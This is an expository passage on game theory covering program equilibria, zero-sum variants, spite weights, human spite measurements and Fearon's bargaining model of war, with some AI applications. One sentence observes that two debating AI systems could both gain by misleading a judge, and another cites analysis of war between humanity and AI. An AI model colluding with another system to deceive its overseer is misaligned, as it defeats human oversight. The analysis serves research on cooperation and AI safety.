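At $d = 2$ the game is no longer strictly competitive, because both players prefer 2 each to the 1.75 they would get from mixing 50-50. Reading each other's source code still gains them nothing, since each can guarantee 2 and no outcome pays more than 4 in total. Strict competition is therefore sufficient for the result but not necessary. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the guaranteed payoffs are the only program equilibrium payoffs exactly when no other feasible payoff pair gives both players at least as much.

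Contests over money can fail the definition for a related reason. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that a transfer of resources can be zero-sum in the resource but far from zero-sum in what the players value. Suppose two people play Matching Pennies for \$100, and each values an amount of money at its square root. A fair game gives each an even chance of \$100, worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{100} = 5$. Now add a third action, "split", which counts as heads unless both players choose it, in which case they get \$50 each. The money still adds up to \$100 in every cell, and either player can still guarantee an expected value of 5 by tossing a coin between heads and tails. But two programs that use each other's source code to recognise one another can both choose to split, which is worth $\sqrt{50}$ (about 7.07) to each player.

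### Games that share their equilibria with a zero-sum game

Some weaker forms of opposition consider only one player's choices at a time. Heyman and Gupta (2019) explain in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* that a game is unilaterally competitive if any change of strategy by one player that raises that player's payoff lowers the other's, and vice versa. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because defecting always helps the defector and hurts the other player. It isn't strictly competitive, because both players gain if they both switch from defection to cooperation.

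Moulin and Vial studied another such class in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). A game is strategically zero-sum if there is a zero-sum game in which each player ranks their own strategies in the same order as in the original game, whatever strategy the other player uses (definition restated in Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, 2022). Every Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, since each player ranks defection first whatever the other does.

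With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the match is even closer. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does, so player 1's expected payoff is $1 - p + 3q$, where $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities of cooperating. Player 1 does not control $3q$. Replacing $1 + 3q$ with $q$, and making the same change for player 2, gives a zero-sum game. Replacing $1 + 3q$ with $-q$ instead, again for both players, gives a game in which their payoffs are always equal.

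| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Zero-sum version | Common-interest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Only player 2 cooperates** | 4, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, a player gains 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call the part of a payoff that a player's own choice cannot affect "non-strategic". Heyman and Gupta prove that changing this part never changes the Nash equilibria, because the change adds the same amount to all of a player's options. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that such additions, together with rescaling, are the only cell-by-cell changes that preserve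 the equilibria of every game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that can read each other can raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. They gain nothing in the zero-sum version, and in the common-interest version mutual defection is already the best outcome. Nash equilibrium ignores the part of player 1's payoff that depends only on player 2's action, because player 1 cannot change it by choosing a different action. Player 1 can change it by choosing a different program, since player 2's program can read that program before deciding whether to cooperate.

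Correlated signals don't have this power. Suppose a trusted device draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has an expected payoff equal to the game's value. Moulin and Vial proved that strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which such signals cannot improve on any Nash equilibrium where both players give every action some probability. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, but signals don't help there either, because a player told to cooperate would gain by defecting.

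A modified Matching Pennies has one. Keep the usual payoffs, but let each player also receive 3 whenever the other plays heads.

| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays heads** | 4, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays tails** | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is still for both players to mix 50-50, which now gives each an expected payoff of 1.5. By Moulin and Vial's theorem, no signal can improve on it. If both players submit the same program, which plays heads against its own text and tails against any other text, they get 4 and 2. A player who submits a different program faces tails and gets at most 1.

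### Three players

In a three-player zero-sum game, two of the players can still both gain by cooperating. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* notes that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, while C makes no choices and loses the total that A and B earn. If A and B defect, the three payoffs are $(1, 1, -2)$. If A and B both submit the same program, which cooperates only when the other program's text is identical to its own, the payoffs are $(3, 3, -6)$. The payoffs add up to zero in both cases, but in the second A and B each get 2 more and C gets 4 less.

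The two-player proof relied on the guaranteed payoffs adding up to zero, which left no surplus for the players to share. Here A and B can each guarantee 1, but C can guarantee only −6, so the three guarantees add up to −4. A and B together gain the missing 4 by reading each other's programs, and C would give up as much as 4 of its own payoff to keep the programs hidden. Two opponents can gain this way whenever a third party takes the loss, as when two debating AI systems both mislead a judge.

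Even without readable programs, a zero-sum game with three players need not have a value. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues study networks in which each player plays separate two-player games with their neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. In one example, the middle player plays Matching Pennies against two neighbours, trying to differ from the first and match the second. The first neighbour can only play heads. If the second also plays heads, the middle player breaks even with either action, winning 1 from one neighbour and losing 1 to the other. If the middle player always plays tails, the payoffs to the first neighbour, the middle player and the second neighbour are $(-1, 0, 1)$. If the middle player tosses a coin, they are $(0, 0, 0)$. Both are Nash equilibria, so the middle player can change the neighbours' payoffs without losing anything.

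Cai and colleagues show that these networks share a property with two-player zero-sum games: if players independently choose actions with the frequencies they have in any correlated equilibrium, they are playing a Nash equilibrium. The game between A, B and C belongs to this class if the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each act of cooperation then raises A and B's total payoff by 2, so C's loss is the sum of one part that depends only on A's action and another that depends only on B's. A and B still defect when they receive correlated signals, but programs that can read each other move the payoffs from $(1, 1, -2)$ to $(3, 3, -6)$.

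## How much spite makes two players' interests exactly opposed

Two players who could both gain money may still have exactly opposed interests if each wants the other to do badly. It depends on how much money each would give up to hurt the other.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the players' material payoffs, meaning what each gets before any feeling about the other's payoff counts. Player 1's spite weight, $\alpha_1$, is how many units of own material payoff player 1 would give up to take one unit from player 2. Player 2's weight, $\alpha_2$, works the same way. The payoffs that the players act on are then

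$$u_1 = m_1 - \alpha_1 m_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 = m_2 - \alpha_2 m_1.$$

A player with a weight of 0 cares only about their own payoff. One with a weight of 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to make the other lose a dollar. A negative weight means goodwill. The idea of adding a share of the other player's payoff to one's own dates back to the 1880s, according to *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017).

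A positive weight can come from self-interest as well as malice. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, point out that a firm may want a rival to overpay because that leaves the rival a weaker competitor. They study auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose a bidder has a weight of 1, the only rival bids honestly, and the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best bid is then halfway between the bidder's own value and 1. Bidding this much sometimes wins the item at a loss, but on average the harm to the rival more than makes up for it.

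### The product of the two weights

If the two weights multiply to 1, the game is strictly competitive. Since $\alpha_1 = 1/\alpha_2$, player 2's payoff is

$$u_2 = m_2 - \alpha_2 m_1 = -\alpha_2\,(m_1 - \alpha_1 m_2) = -\alpha_2 u_1,$$

so whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's.

The converse holds in any game with varied outcomes, meaning that the pairs of material payoffs don't all lie on one straight line. Suppose such a game is strictly competitive once spite counts. By the theorem of Adler and colleagues, there are then numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu$ such that $u_2 = -\lambda u_1 - \mu$ in every outcome. Substituting the definitions and collecting terms gives

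$$(\lambda - \alpha_2)\,m_1 + (1 - \lambda\alpha_1)\,m_2 = -\mu.$$

This is the equation of a straight line unless both brackets are zero. The outcomes don't lie on a line, so $\lambda = \alpha_2$ and $\lambda\alpha_1 = 1$, which gives $\alpha_1\alpha_2 = 1$.

The condition for opposed interests is different when a game's outcomes all lie on one line. In Matching Pennies $m_2 = -m_1$, so player 1's payoff becomes $(1+\alpha_1)m_1$, and spite only scales up the payoffs of a game that was already strictly competitive. If the players always receive equal amounts, their interests are opposed when one spite weight is above 1 and the other is below 1, because one player then wants both to receive less and the other wants both to receive more.

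The product of the two weights doesn't depend on the units in which either player's payoffs are written, so the test for exact opposition doesn't require the players' payoffs to be in comparable units. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and both payoffs are in dollars. If player 1's payoffs are now written in cents, player 1 would give up 50 cents to take a dollar from player 2, so $\alpha_1$ becomes 50. Player 2 would give up 0.005 dollars to take one cent from player 1, so $\alpha_2$ becomes 0.005. The product is 0.25 in both cases. Each weight on its own does depend on the units. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, warns that the weight in his model has a meaning only if all players' payoffs are in the same, comparable units.

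A player might also resent the other's satisfaction and not just the other's money. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate another agent's preferences, and those preferences may themselves be spiteful. The payoffs then depend on each other: $u_1 = m_1 - \alpha_1 u_2$ and $u_2 = m_2 - \alpha_2 u_1$. Solving the two equations gives

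$$u_1 = \frac{m_1 - \alpha_1 m_2}{1 - \alpha_1\alpha_2}.$$

As long as the product is below 1, this is the earlier payoff multiplied by a positive number, so the players want the same things as before. When the product is 1, the denominator is zero and the equations usually have no solution.

### Which gains both players still want

Suppose some change would raise player 1's material payoff by $g_1$ and player 2's by $g_2$. Player 1 welcomes it if $g_1 > \alpha_1 g_2$, and player 2 welcomes it if $g_2 > \alpha_2 g_1$. Both welcome it only if

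$$\alpha_1 < \frac{g_1}{g_2} < \frac{1}{\alpha_2}.$$

When both weights are 0, any change that makes both players richer pleases both. When both are 0.5, such a change pleases both only if neither gains more than twice as much as the other. When both are 0.9, their gains must be nearly equal, with a ratio between 0.9 and about 1.11. The upper limit on the ratio is $1/(\alpha_1\alpha_2)$ times the lower one, a factor of 4 at weights of 0.5 and about 1.23 at 0.9. When the product of the weights is 1, the limits are equal and no joint gain pleases both players.

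An example in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) shows the range closing. Bidder A values an item at 5 and bidder B values it at 10. The highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. With both spite weights at 0.1, Sharma and Sandholm find that A would rather lose and B would rather win at any price between about 5.5 and 9.5. If B buys the item at a price $\rho$ in this range, A avoids overpaying by $\rho - 5$ and B makes a profit of $10 - \rho$. Putting these two gains into the condition above gives the range for other weights.

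| Both spite weights | Lowest price at which A prefers to lose | Highest price at which B prefers to win |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| **0.1** | 5.45 | 9.55 |
| **0.5** | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| **0.9** | 7.37 | 7.63 |
| **1** | 7.50 | 7.50 |

Within the range, the two bidders agree on who should get the item but disagree about the price. At weights of 0.9, they have only 0.26 to disagree about. Sharma and Sandholm also derive a formula for the bids when neither bidder knows the other's value, and it contains the expression $1 - \alpha_A\alpha_B$.

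### Spite on both sides of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players have the same spite weight $\alpha$. Mutual cooperation is then worth $3 - 3\alpha$ to each and mutual defection $1 - \alpha$. Cooperation is better by

$$(3 - 3\alpha) - (1 - \alpha) = 2(1 - \alpha),$$

which stays above zero until $\alpha$ reaches 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 - 0\cdot\alpha = 5$ at any weight, and the cooperator gets $-5\alpha$.

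| Both spite weights | Both cooperate | Both defect | Gain from cooperating | Exploited cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

At every weight below 1, the four payoffs keep the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. By defecting, each player can guarantee $1 - \alpha$ and hold the other to the same amount. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, therefore remains in equilibrium with itself. Players with weights of 0.9 can still use it to cooperate, although they gain a tenth as much from cooperating as selfish players would.

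Unequal agreements fail at much lower levels of spite. Selfish players can sustain an agreement in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. Compared with mutual defection, player 1 gains 3 and player 2 gains 0.5, a ratio of 6 to 1. With both spite weights at 0.5, the limit is 2 to 1, so player 2 would prefer mutual defection.

More generally, if player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and player 2 always cooperates, their material payoffs are $5 - 2p$ and $3p$, and their gains over mutual defection are $4 - 2p$ and $3p - 1$. Player 2 accepts if $3p - 1 \ge \alpha(4 - 2p)$, or

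$$p \ge \frac{1 + 4\alpha}{3 + 2\alpha}.$$

A selfish player 2 would tolerate player 1 defecting up to two times in three. With a spite weight of 0.5 the limit is one time in four, and with a weight of 0.9 it is one time in 24.

### A spiteful player and a selfish one

If player 1 has a weight of 1 and player 2 has a weight of 0, the product is 0, so the players are far from exactly opposed. The condition on gains becomes $g_1/g_2 > 1$, because player 1 welcomes any joint gain in which it gains more than player 2, and player 2 welcomes any gain of its own.

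Ordinary mutual cooperation doesn't meet this condition, because player 1 cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, which is 0 whether both cooperate or both defect. Suppose instead that player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects a third of the time. The material payoffs are

$$m_1 = \tfrac23\cdot 3 + \tfrac13\cdot 5 = \tfrac{11}{3}, \qquad m_2 = \tfrac23\cdot 3 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 = 2.$$

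Counting spite, player 1 gets $\tfrac{11}{3} - 2 = \tfrac53$, compared with 0 under mutual defection. Player 2 gets 2, compared with 1. Both prefer this arrangement to mutual defection, so two copies of a suitable program can sustain it, although player 2 gets 1 less than under full cooperation.

The players can negotiate how often player 1 defects. If player 1 defects with probability $d$, player 1 gets $5d$ and player 2 gets $3 - 3d$. Any $d$ between 0 and $\tfrac23$ leaves both at least as well off as mutual defection. A more spiteful player 1 has to defect more often to be satisfied. At a weight of 9, player 1 has to defect at least 55% of the time, so player 2 can get at most about 1.34.

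However large player 1's weight is, some agreement remains, because player 1 still cares a little about money. Pure spite removes this last concern, and the weight $\alpha$ can't express it, since it would have to be infinite. Some writers on auctions use a formula that can. In *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, a player with a spite coefficient of $\beta$ maximises

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{own profit} - \beta\times\text{the other's profit}.$$

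A coefficient of 0 is self-interest and a coefficient of 1 is pure spite, which the paper calls malicious. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, mix the two motives in the same way. Dividing the formula by $1-\beta$ shows that $\alpha = \beta/(1-\beta)$. With this substitution, $\alpha_1\alpha_2 = 1$ turns into

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1.$$

Two players with coefficients of one half satisfy the condition, and so do a purely spiteful player and a selfish one. In the second case, the spiteful player wants to minimize the same payoff that the selfish player wants to maximize, so no deal can benefit both, even though only one of them is spiteful.

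### A shared interest in harm

When the product of the weights exceeds 1, the players again have a common interest, this time in losing. Suppose a change costs player 1 an amount $l_1$ and player 2 an amount $l_2$. Player 1 welcomes it if $\alpha_1 l_2 > l_1$, and player 2 welcomes it if $\alpha_2 l_1 > l_2$. Both do if

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_2} < \frac{l_1}{l_2} < \alpha_1,$$

which is possible only if $\alpha_1\alpha_2 > 1$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with both weights at 2, mutual cooperation is worth −3 to each player and mutual defection −1, so both would rather be poor together.

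Readable programs can then help the players hurt themselves. Suppose each player can burn some of their own property, so that the owner loses 3 and the other player loses 1. The table shows the payoffs the players act on when both spite weights are 2.

| | Player 2 refrains | Player 2 burns |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | 5, −1 |
| **Player 1 burns** | −1, 5 | 4, 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which burning takes the place of cooperation. Each player enjoys the other's loss, but not enough to outweigh their own loss from burning, so without readable programs neither burns anything. If both submit the matching version of Tennenholtz's program, both burn, and each ends up 4 poorer in material terms but 4 better off once spite is counted. If both weights are 1, the same game is zero-sum and the players gain nothing from the programs. If both are above 3, each player would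 burn without any agreement.

The players don't both have to be extremely spiteful to prefer a change that costs them both money. If player 1's weight is 4 and player 2's is 0.5, the product is 2. A change that costs player 1 three dollars and player 2 one dollar is worth $-3 + 4 = 1$ to player 1 and $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ to player 2. Player 2 would give up only 50 cents to take a dollar from player 1, but player 1 is willing to lose three dollars, which is enough for player 2 to accept losing one.

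Most published models exclude this case. Levine assumes that weights lie strictly between −1 and 1, which keeps the product below 1. Sharma and Sandholm allow weights from 0 to 1, so the product reaches 1 only if both bidders have a weight of 1.

### How spiteful people are

In biology, the usual starting point is the work of W. D. Hamilton, who explained in 1970 how evolution could favour harming others at a cost to oneself. A gene for such behaviour can spread if the harm falls on individuals who are less likely than average to carry it. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (2020) gives the condition for an act that costs the actor $C$ and changes the victim's reproductive success by $B$, a negative number:

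$$-C + \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{1 - Q_2}\,B > 0.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the actor's genetic similarity to the victim, and $Q_2$ is the actor's similarity to those who benefit from the victim's loss. The fraction is the victim's relatedness to the actor. If it is negative, its absolute value serves as the spite weight. For example, if $Q_1 = 0.1$ and $Q_2 = 0.28$, the relatedness is −0.25, so selection favors harming the victim only if the victim loses more than four times as much as the actor. If the harm falls on everyone alike, $Q_1$ equals $Q_2$ and the weight is zero.

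*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) reports that examples of spite that evolved this way are extremely rare. Among humans, however, acts that leave both sides worse off are surprisingly common.

John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz proposed another route in 2003, in which individuals compete with those they happen to meet, so doing better than a neighbour matters more than doing well. Karev's *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) uses their model to study competition between populations with spite weights from 0 to 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the populations without spite win. With payoffs of 4, 3, −2 and −3, those with a weight of 1 win. The reason appears to be that defection spreads in both games, after which everyone scores $1-\alpha$ times the payoff for mutual defection. Spite moves that payoff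 towards zero, which lowers a payoff of 1 but raises a payoff of −2. The outcome therefore depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale, so it is weak evidence about how much spite evolution would produce.

Levine estimated people's weights from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of \$10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so a selfish responder would accept almost any demand. Levine used the final rounds of experiments in four countries, after the players had had time to learn the game. Responders accepted every demand of about \$5, 82% of demands of about \$6, and 65% of larger ones.

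Rejecting a demand for \$6 means giving up \$4 to cost the other player \$6, which requires a spite weight above two thirds. Rejecting a demand for \$7 requires only a weight above three sevenths. Rejecting an equal split requires a weight above 1, and no player rejected one.

No fixed set of weights fitted the data. Responders rejected offers so often that many had to be quite spiteful, but proposers came from the same population and demanded less than people that spiteful should have. Levine therefore let a player's weight depend partly on how spiteful the other player seemed. In the version he settled on, 20% of people have a basic spite weight of 0.9, 52% have a weight of 0.22, and 28% feel goodwill, with a weight of −0.29. Levine chose the figure of 0.9, but the data show only that the most spiteful group's weight is above 0.73.

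In Levine's model, a player's weight towards a particular opponent is an average of the two players' basic weights, with the opponent's counting 0.45 times as much as the player's own. This formula gives the products for players who know each other's basic weights.

| Basic weights of the pair | Share of random pairs | Weights towards each other | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9 and 0.9** | 4% | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.81 |
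| **0.9 and 0.22** | 21% | 0.69 and 0.43 | 0.30 |
| **0.22 and 0.22** | 27% | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.05 |

In the remaining 48% of pairs, at least one player has basic goodwill. Only one random pair in 25 comes close to exact opposition, and even then both players would welcome an equal gain for each.

These figures probably overstate how spiteful people are towards strangers. Taken literally, they mean that 72% of people would pay 20 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar, which is hard to reconcile with how little vandalism there is. Responders in the ultimatum game have also just received a greedy demand, so they may reject it more out of anger at the demand than from a general wish to harm. Levine mentions a four-player experiment in which people could hurt one another but rarely did, less often than his estimated weights predict even after he divides them by the number of opponents.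 Macé and colleagues conclude that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere.

Some people harm strangers who have done nothing to them, at least when it costs them nothing. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* describes an experiment that gave people repeated chances to do this to anonymous others. Most were either consistently spiteful or consistently not. The weight model predicts this split, because any positive weight, however small, makes harm worth doing when it costs nothing. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how large the weights are.

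Psychologists more often measure social value orientation, which is how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. In the version that Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, use, people make six choices, each among nine ways of allocating points to themselves and another person. The score is an angle,

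$$\arctan\left(\frac{\text{average for other} - 50}{\text{average for self} - 50}\right),$$

and a person who scores below −12.04° counts as competitive. In the human sample, the most common scores were 35°, 37° and 8°, all on the side of goodwill. No competitive score accounted for more than 5% of the people.

The cut-off corresponds to a spite weight of $\tfrac37$, or about 0.43. For someone with a constant positive weight, only one of the six choices depends on its size. The options in that choice range from 100 points for the person and 50 for the other to 85 and 15. Giving up 15 points to make the other person lose 35 is worthwhile only at a weight above $\tfrac{15}{35} = \tfrac37$. Positive weights below this produce a score of −7.8°, and weights above it produce −16.3°, with the cut-off halfway between them. A person with a weight of 0.5 therefore gets the same score as one with a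 weight of 5, although two people with a weight of 0.5 would share most joint gains and two with a weight of 5 would agree to ruin each other.

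## The view that transparency works wherever interests are not wholly opposed

Spite narrows the set of gains that two players both want, but some remain as long as the product of their spite weights is below 1. On an optimistic view, two sides that can inspect each other and bind themselves, as readable programs can, should be able to reach an outcome they both prefer to conflict whenever one exists. War is a hard test of this view, because the sides want opposite things but both lose by fighting.

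### Why two sides fight a war that costs both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever go to war. Fighting is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. Many scholars thought it enough to show that each side expected to win more than it would lose. Fearon replied that this doesn't explain why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred.

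In his model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A therefore expects $p - c_A$ from war and B expects $1 - p - c_B$. If they settle peacefully, with a share $x$ for A and the rest for B, both do better than by fighting whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the combined cost of fighting. Fearon's example is a dispute over \$100, in which each side can pay \$20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth \$30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than \$30.

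The range exists if there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Rational sides can still miss it because they have private information, cannot commit to a deal, or miscoordinate, settling on strategies that clash when a better pair was available.

Private information can make the range seem to disappear. If each side in the \$100 dispute is sure it would win, each expects \$80 from war and neither will accept less. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance of winning. The Japanese knew more about both armies, and Russia refused to compromise.

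In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human ability. Goldstein expects information and commitment problems to be especially severe there, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps. Two AI systems that could read each other's code would have to guess less about each other.

### How inspection deals with private information

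Telling the other side the truth often doesn't convince it, because a side that would back down has every reason to make the same threats as one that would fight. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A program's code, unlike a diplomat's warning, shows what the program will do.

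But inspection may reveal too much. Japan could not have proved its strength in 1904 by explaining how it planned to win, since that would have helped Russia prepare. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) include this problem in a model of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspection that reveals its army's strength also reveals where the weak point is.

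Suppose a strong country 2 wins a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 rejects the offer and fights, for an expected payoff of 0.6. If it let inspectors in, country 1 would offer it 0.6 but would then attack the weak point they revealed. If that attack lowers its payoff by 0.2, country 2 ends up with 0.4, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

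Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has committed to offering a strong opponent 0.7 and to not exploiting the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than they would get from war. Without the weak point, conditions would be unnecessary, because a strong country would willingly prove its strength and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness.

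DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a theorem about players who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on one another's commitments. Any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if they give each player at least what the others could hold that player to without revealing their own secrets. These include all efficient payoffs that meet this condition, where efficient means that no player can do better without another doing worse. In equilibrium, the players commit to reveal their secrets only to those who submit matching commitments and to punish anyone who submits something else.

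Their proof uses commitments that recognise one another exactly. They also construct programs that respond to what the other programs would do. To avoid endless simulation, these programs cooperate without checking with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each level of simulation. A deviator can exploit this, but gains at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

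Reading a program's source code could reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code in full and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They wrote in 2022 that neither human institutions nor AI systems could yet achieve this degree of transparency and commitment, and they present the theorem as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

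### How binding programs deal with broken promises

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if one cannot commit to keeping a deal. Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. Suppose a territory yields 1 a year and both states value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state, B, would win a war today with probability 70%, but from next year its chance will be 40%. War costs B 1.

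If B attacks now, it expects $7 - 1 = 6$. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. Next year A will offer only what B could then get by fighting, which is $4 - 1 = 3$, or 2.7 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.7, so B attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent split that gave B 65% to war, because B would get 6.5 and A would get 3.5, while A can expect at most 3 from war. They can't reach this deal if A is free to break it once it is stronger, but they can if A submits a program that honours the split and that A cannot later change.

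A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and each wins 65% of the time if it strikes first and 50% if both attack at once. Each side then needs at least 0.55 to give up a surprise attack, but the whole territory is worth only 1, so no division satisfies both. Programs can remove the surprise. If both sides submit a program that attacks unless the other program is identical, they can split the territory evenly. If one side instead submits a program that plans a surprise attack, the other side's program attacks too, and the first side gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal by themselves, but they can make the other causes of war worse.

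Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, prove how far conditional commitment can go. In Tennenholtz's theorem, the programs toss separate coins. Kalai and colleagues show that two players can reach every combination of payoffs that gives each at least the guaranteed payoff, even if producing it requires a shared coin. The commitments are voluntary, because either player may still play the original game without one. An example is their game of fight or relinquish:

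| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. If both independently fight with probability $q$, each expects $10q - 8q^2$, which is at most 3.125. Choosing one of the two unequal cells at random would give each an average of 5, but the players must agree on which cell.

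They can make this choice without a referee. Each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the players' commitment devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. Otherwise, the roles are reversed. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so player 1 fights. As long as one player's number is random, the other cannot bias the result. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallbacks, and a player who rejects the plan faces an opponent who fights.

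Neither player may see the other's number before choosing their own. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic substitute in which each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The other player cannot tell whether it has two or three prime factors until the player who submitted it reveals them.

Such lotteries also help when the sides cannot divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon notes that the sides in disputes like this could in principle settle them by lottery or by taking turns, and that Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars.

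### Spite in the bargaining range

The states in Fearon's model care only about their own shares and costs. To add spite, let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be the two sides' spite weights. A side with weight $\alpha$ welcomes a joint gain only if its own gain is more than $\alpha$ times the other side's.

Compared with war, a peaceful share of $x$ gives A a gain of $g_A = x - (p - c_A)$ and B a gain of $g_B = (p + c_B) - x$. Together these gains always equal the total cost saved, $c_A + c_B$. A's condition $g_A > \alpha_A g_B$ therefore becomes

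$$g_A > \frac{\alpha_A}{1+\alpha_A}\,(c_A + c_B),$$

and B's condition is the same with the letters exchanged. Each side, in other words, demands a fixed fraction of the savings to make up for the other side's gain. What remains after both demands is the width of the bargaining range:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_A}{1+\alpha_A} - \frac{\alpha_B}{1+\alpha_B}\right)(c_A + c_B) \;=\; \frac{(1-\alpha_A\alpha_B)(c_A+c_B)}{(1+\alpha_A)(1+\alpha_B)}.$$

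The table gives the width when war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. It also gives the splits that remain in Fearon's \$100 dispute, where war costs each side \$20.

| Both spite weights | Width with costs of 0.1 each | A's share of the \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.2 | \$30 to \$70 |
| **0.5** | 0.067 | \$43.33 to \$56.67 |
| **0.9** | 0.011 | \$48.95 to \$51.05 |
| **1** | 0 | \$50 only |

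At a weight of 1, the only remaining split leaves both sides exactly as satisfied as war would. Above 1, both sides would rather fight than divide the money evenly.

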